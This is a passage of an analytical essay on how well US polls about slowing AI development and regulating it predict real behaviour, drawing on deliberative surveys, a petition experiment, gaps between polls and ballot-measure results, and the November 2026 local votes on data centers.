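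Fathom warns that the argument about competitiveness could erode agreement between the parties. There is some reason to expect this. Trump opposes slowing down, citing China, and if Freeder and colleagues are right that many people have no stable views on policy issues, some of his supporters could follow him. Democrats might also become more attached to caution because he opposes it. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

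There is also evidence against a quick partisan split. In early 2026, majorities across the political spectrum told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little about AI. By the fall, Ortutay and Sanders still described concern about the pace as bipartisan, and few people thought either party was better at handling AI. Fox's December question already included the argument about China, which didn't persuade most Republicans. It might persuade more of them coming from a politician they trust, which a neutral survey question can't imitate.

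None of the polls in the table repeated the same question over time, so they can't show whether the parties are moving apart. A growing split might also be hard to see in the national figures. If Republicans were a third of the public and their support for a slower pace fell by 30 points while everyone else's stayed the same, Quinnipiac's 77% would become 67%, still a large majority. The effect in Congress could be much larger. A treaty to slow AI down would need two-thirds of the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties, and their voters already disagree most about international cooperation.

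## Surveys checked against argument, petitions and votes

A senator deciding whether to back a treaty on AI would want to know whether voters would stand by their survey answers after hearing a debate, and whether they would act on them. Trade-off questions are only a rough guide, because respondents read just a sentence or two about a cost before answering. Surveys that present a full debate are better guides, as are petitions and ballot measures.

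### Hearing both sides before deciding

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing on a proposal, followed by arguments for and against it. Respondents rate how convincing each argument is before saying whether they favor the proposal. According to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material to make sure it was balanced and used the strongest arguments.

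The first proposal in its 2025 survey would require new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or medical coverage, to pass tests by the government or an approved third party. Respondents read five arguments for the tests, alternating with five against. One opposing argument was that companies would pass the costs on to consumers, and 60% found it convincing. Another was that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. Although 69% found that argument convincing, 79% favored the proposal.

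The table gives the most convincing argument for and against each of five proposals in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire*. The last column gives the smallest possible share of respondents who found the opposing argument convincing and still favored the proposal.

| Proposal | Best argument for | Best argument against | Favor | Convinced by the opposition but in favor |
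|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 84% | 69% | 79% | At least 48% |
| Disclose training data to the government | 80% | 66% | 74% | At least 40% |
| Label deepfakes | 84% | 57% | 80% | At least 37% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads | 82% | 56% | 80% | At least 36% |
| Seek a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% | 64% | 74% | At least 38% |

These people had read a serious objection and accepted that it had some merit, which an "even if" clause in a survey question can't show. Steven Kull, the program's director, concludes in a University of Maryland announcement that the public is wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

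Some of the ratings probably reflect yes-saying, though, a tendency to call most arguments convincing. Republicans found every argument against testing more convincing than Democrats did, but they were also slightly more likely to favor testing (84% to 81%). Independents generally found the arguments on both sides less convincing, and only 63% favored testing. Respondents are less likely to answer "very convincing" out of politeness, and the gap between the arguments for and against was wider on that rating. Forty-seven percent gave it to the strongest argument for testing, about people whom an AI program had wrongly accused of fraud, and 25% gave it to the strongest argument against.

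Some of the final support was also lukewarm. Respondents rated how acceptable the testing proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable", and 70% chose 6 or higher. So at least 9% favored the proposal but rated it "just tolerable" or worse.

Respondents gave their opinions only after the briefing, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed minds. Support could have fallen from 90% or risen from 70%. Asking a random half of the sample to decide without reading the arguments would have settled this. With 1,202 respondents, the comparison could have detected a change of about 6 or 7 points, before allowing for weighting.

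In the Maryland survey, 60% were convinced by an argument that AI weapons would be more accurate and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage. But 74% still favored the treaty, which would require a human to decide whether to fire. This result seems to conflict with the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, in which most people gave up the human pilot after reading that the pilot was more likely to hit civilians.

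The difference may arise because the drone experiment presented the claim about accuracy as an established fact. In the Maryland survey, one side made the claim and the other disputed it, arguing that nobody will know how well these weapons work until armies use them in battle. The drone experiment therefore suggests what people would want if the evidence were settled. Since it is still in dispute, the Maryland survey is a better guide to what they want now.

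The treaty would also reduce national control by letting a United Nations agency inspect American weapons. Only 34% accepted a loss of national control when Fathom asked about coordination on AGI. Republicans supported the treaty almost as much as Democrats (75% to 77%), although they are usually much less keen on international cooperation. The briefing compared the treaty to existing ones on nuclear and chemical weapons, which may have made inspections seem normal. People may also be more willing to give up control over a type of weapon than over a whole technology.

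In a *deliberative poll*, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI with Meta in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum was about how chatbots should behave, including whether they should use past conversations to improve their answers, so its results can't show whether people would still support human control or slower AI development after a weekend of discussion.

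### Promising to sign and signing

People can be convinced by an argument without acting on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RFBerlin, tested whether political messages about AI would lead people to act. The survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

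Most respondents read a short statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and jobs, chosen at random from three versions. The politician either predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology (optimistic), predicted job losses and lower wages and promised to protect workers (pessimistic), or called the future uncertain and promised to do both (balanced). A control group of 3,304 read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements.

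The first row of the table shows the control group's answers. The other rows show how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want political action and less likely to say they would take any themselves. A campaign that tested this message with an ordinary poll would have counted it as a success.

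Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, and suggest this helps explain why politicians say so little about it. The results for the pessimistic statement don't fit that conclusion well, because it changed opinions the most but didn't measurably reduce willingness to sign. Its true effect on signing could be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points.

The design also leaves open why the other two statements reduced willingness. All three groups that read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and the control group did not. If this tired people and made them less willing to sign, the pessimistic statement may have motivated people enough to make up for it. A control group that read a statement on an unrelated subject would have shown whether this happened. Alternatively, people may have felt less need to sign after a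 politician promised to take care of the problem.

At the end of the survey, people who had said they would sign the petition got a link to it. They made up about 43% of the sample, but only 320 people (3% of the sample) signed, or about one in fifteen of those who had said they would. This gap is much wider than the hypothetical bias in most studies of willingness to pay, but signing was also less convenient than answering a survey question, because people had to wait for the link, leave the survey and sign on a public website. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on whether people said they would sign.

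The petitions also differed in how many people followed through. In the control group, 27% of those who said they would sign a petition chose the optimistic one, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures. The balanced petition received 52% and the pessimistic one 36%. Support for promoting AI without protecting workers therefore seems to have been especially shallow.

The low number of signatures undermines any claim that a large majority in a poll will put pressure on politicians. It doesn't mean that the 64% who wanted politicians to intervene were insincere, since someone can want a law and never sign a petition for it. The changes in policy preferences were short-lived. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer made any measurable difference.

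### Why popular proposals shrink at the ballot box

Voting on a ballot measure takes little more effort than answering a survey, but the result can become law. In 2016, Nevada passed a measure requiring background checks for most private gun sales with 50.4% of the vote, although an estimate based on national surveys put support for background checks in the state at 86%. A similar measure in Maine lost that year with 48%, according to a New York Times essay quoted in Bearing Arms' *NYT Op-Ed* (2025).

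Jonathan Robinson of the voter data firm Catalist and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared the results of about 200 state ballot measures since 1958 with estimates of public opinion in the same states. Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. Polls are therefore a fairly good guide to which measures will do better than others. But measures with very large majorities in polls usually got much smaller ones from voters. This happened to liberal proposals, such as background checks and higher minimum wages, and to conservative ones, such as requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion.

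A ballot measure that polls unusually well will probably get a smaller share of the vote, because polls and votes are imperfectly correlated. Suppose both average 60% support and vary by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, a measure with 86% in the polls should get about 76% to 78% of the vote, even if nothing pushes voters toward "no". Campaigners add to the effect by choosing proposals that poll well, since some of those polls will have been too favorable. But the imperfect correlation would account for only 8 to 10 of the 36 points that Nevada's measure lost.

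Another cause is *status quo bias*, a preference for leaving things as they are. Pollsters usually ask whether people like a policy, while a ballot makes clear that they would be changing the law. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, tested this in 2022 with about 6,000 people and four issues, including background checks. Randomly assigned groups saw a standard poll question, a version that stressed the change from current law, or the language of a real ballot measure. The researchers conclude that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the gap between polls and votes, and that the effect did not always go in the expected direction. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who shifted were mostly unsure or only weakly in favor.

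Opposing campaigns can also win over weak supporters. In spring 2020, polls suggested that two-thirds of Illinois voters supported an amendment to allow higher tax rates on the rich. Opponents warned that it would eventually lead to higher taxes for everyone, and the amendment got 45% of the vote, as City Journal reports. Like a cost clause in a survey, the warning told voters about a possible cost, but it came with months of advertising. Still, Robinson doubts that spending explains most of the gaps, because the side proposing a measure often has plenty of money, as it did in Nevada.

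Differences in turnout explain less of the gap between polls and votes. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, points out that polls often sample all adults, who are slightly more liberal than the people who vote. That could make liberal measures do worse than their polls, but it would make conservative measures do better, and those also fell short.

Polls don't always overstate support. Lewitus (2023), in *2023 ballot initiatives show value of policy polls for legislators*, cites Ohio's 2023 abortion rights amendment, which had 58% support in a poll a month before the election and got 57% of the vote. In Maine, 86% voted to ban foreign spending on elections, more than the 79% who had supported such a ban in a national survey by the Program for Public Consultation, where Lewitus works. The Ohio poll asked about the actual measure after voters had heard much of the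 campaign, so it was closer to an election poll than to a question about a principle.

Support can also drop considerably and still be a majority. Background-check measures passed in three of the four states that New York Times analyst Nate Cohn used to question gun polls, according to a reply in The Hill.

These results suggest that a lopsided AI poll is a better guide to which side has the majority than to how large that majority is. If the safety-testing bill in the AI Policy Institute's poll lost as much support as Nevada's measure did, it would fall from 71% to 35%, and the off switch would fall from 86% to 50%. Nevada is an extreme case, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The institute's question about the bill also mentioned possible drawbacks, which may already have put off some of the people an opposing campaign would win over. Support in Gallup's poll may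 be more likely to fall, because Gallup asked about maintaining safety rules, while a ballot measure would propose new ones.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings that AI runs in, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77% of voters overall rejected data center development, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

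Some of the measures were milder than Mahoney's account, which says that all the other places banned construction or halted planned projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists outright bans in five Ohio communities and bans on data centers using more than 25 megawatts in four others. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters to approve any development costing over $450 million, and several questions in other states were only advisory. Harwood's voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects in general, so their vote was not a clear endorsement of data centers.

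The measures happened to be worded in opposite directions, like reversed items in a survey. In much of Ohio, people voted "yes" to restrict data centers, while in Nevada, New Jersey and parts of Illinois, they voted "no" to proposals that would have allowed or endorsed them. Opponents of data centers won under both wordings, so neither a habit of voting "yes" nor a habit of voting "no" can explain the pattern.

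Status quo bias might still have helped the opponents, because a ban on data centers changes the law but keeps the town as it is. Voters who are wary of change might favor such restrictions for the same reason that others reject new gun laws. They might also favor a slowdown in AI, if they see the technology as the change and the rule as a way to prevent it.

In October, a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found 71% of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers. Another poll that month, of 1,650 Ohio adults, found widespread opposition to building them and to giving them tax breaks, according to The VW Independent's *ONU poll addresses data center expansion* (2026). The vote results look similar, but the communities that voted were not a random sample. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, so votes mostly took place where opposition was already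 organized. We therefore can't tell from the 77% whether a statewide vote would have matched the 71%.

The votes do show that people will give up local benefits to keep data centers out. Trapnell lists jobs, investment, infrastructure and property tax revenue among the benefits a community can lose. Voters weighed these against electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution, most of which would also affect them directly. The results are therefore good evidence for surveys about data centers near people's homes, such as the Annenberg survey in which 61% opposed one. But the ballots rarely offered a compromise, so they can't test the AI Policy Institute's finding that opposition falls when a data center comes with guardrails.

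Local votes against data centers are much weaker evidence about national rules for AI. A voter worried about electricity bills might not object to AI itself, and data centers also run streaming services and social media. A company that one town turns away can often build in another, so local voters gave up tax revenue but hardly any AI progress. They didn't have to decide whether the whole country should develop AI more slowly, even if that risked falling behind China.

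Ohio may hold a broader test. It had 21 of the 41 measures, and its communities had already passed 125 local moratoriums, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. Campaigners now want a statewide vote next year on a constitutional amendment to ban large data centers. Record turnout in November made this harder, because Ohio bases the number of signatures an amendment needs on the votes cast for governor, according to Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. If the amendment reaches the ballot, many people with no data center planned nearby will vote on it, after a campaign in which both sides can advertise. Pollsters could then compare the result with the 71%.
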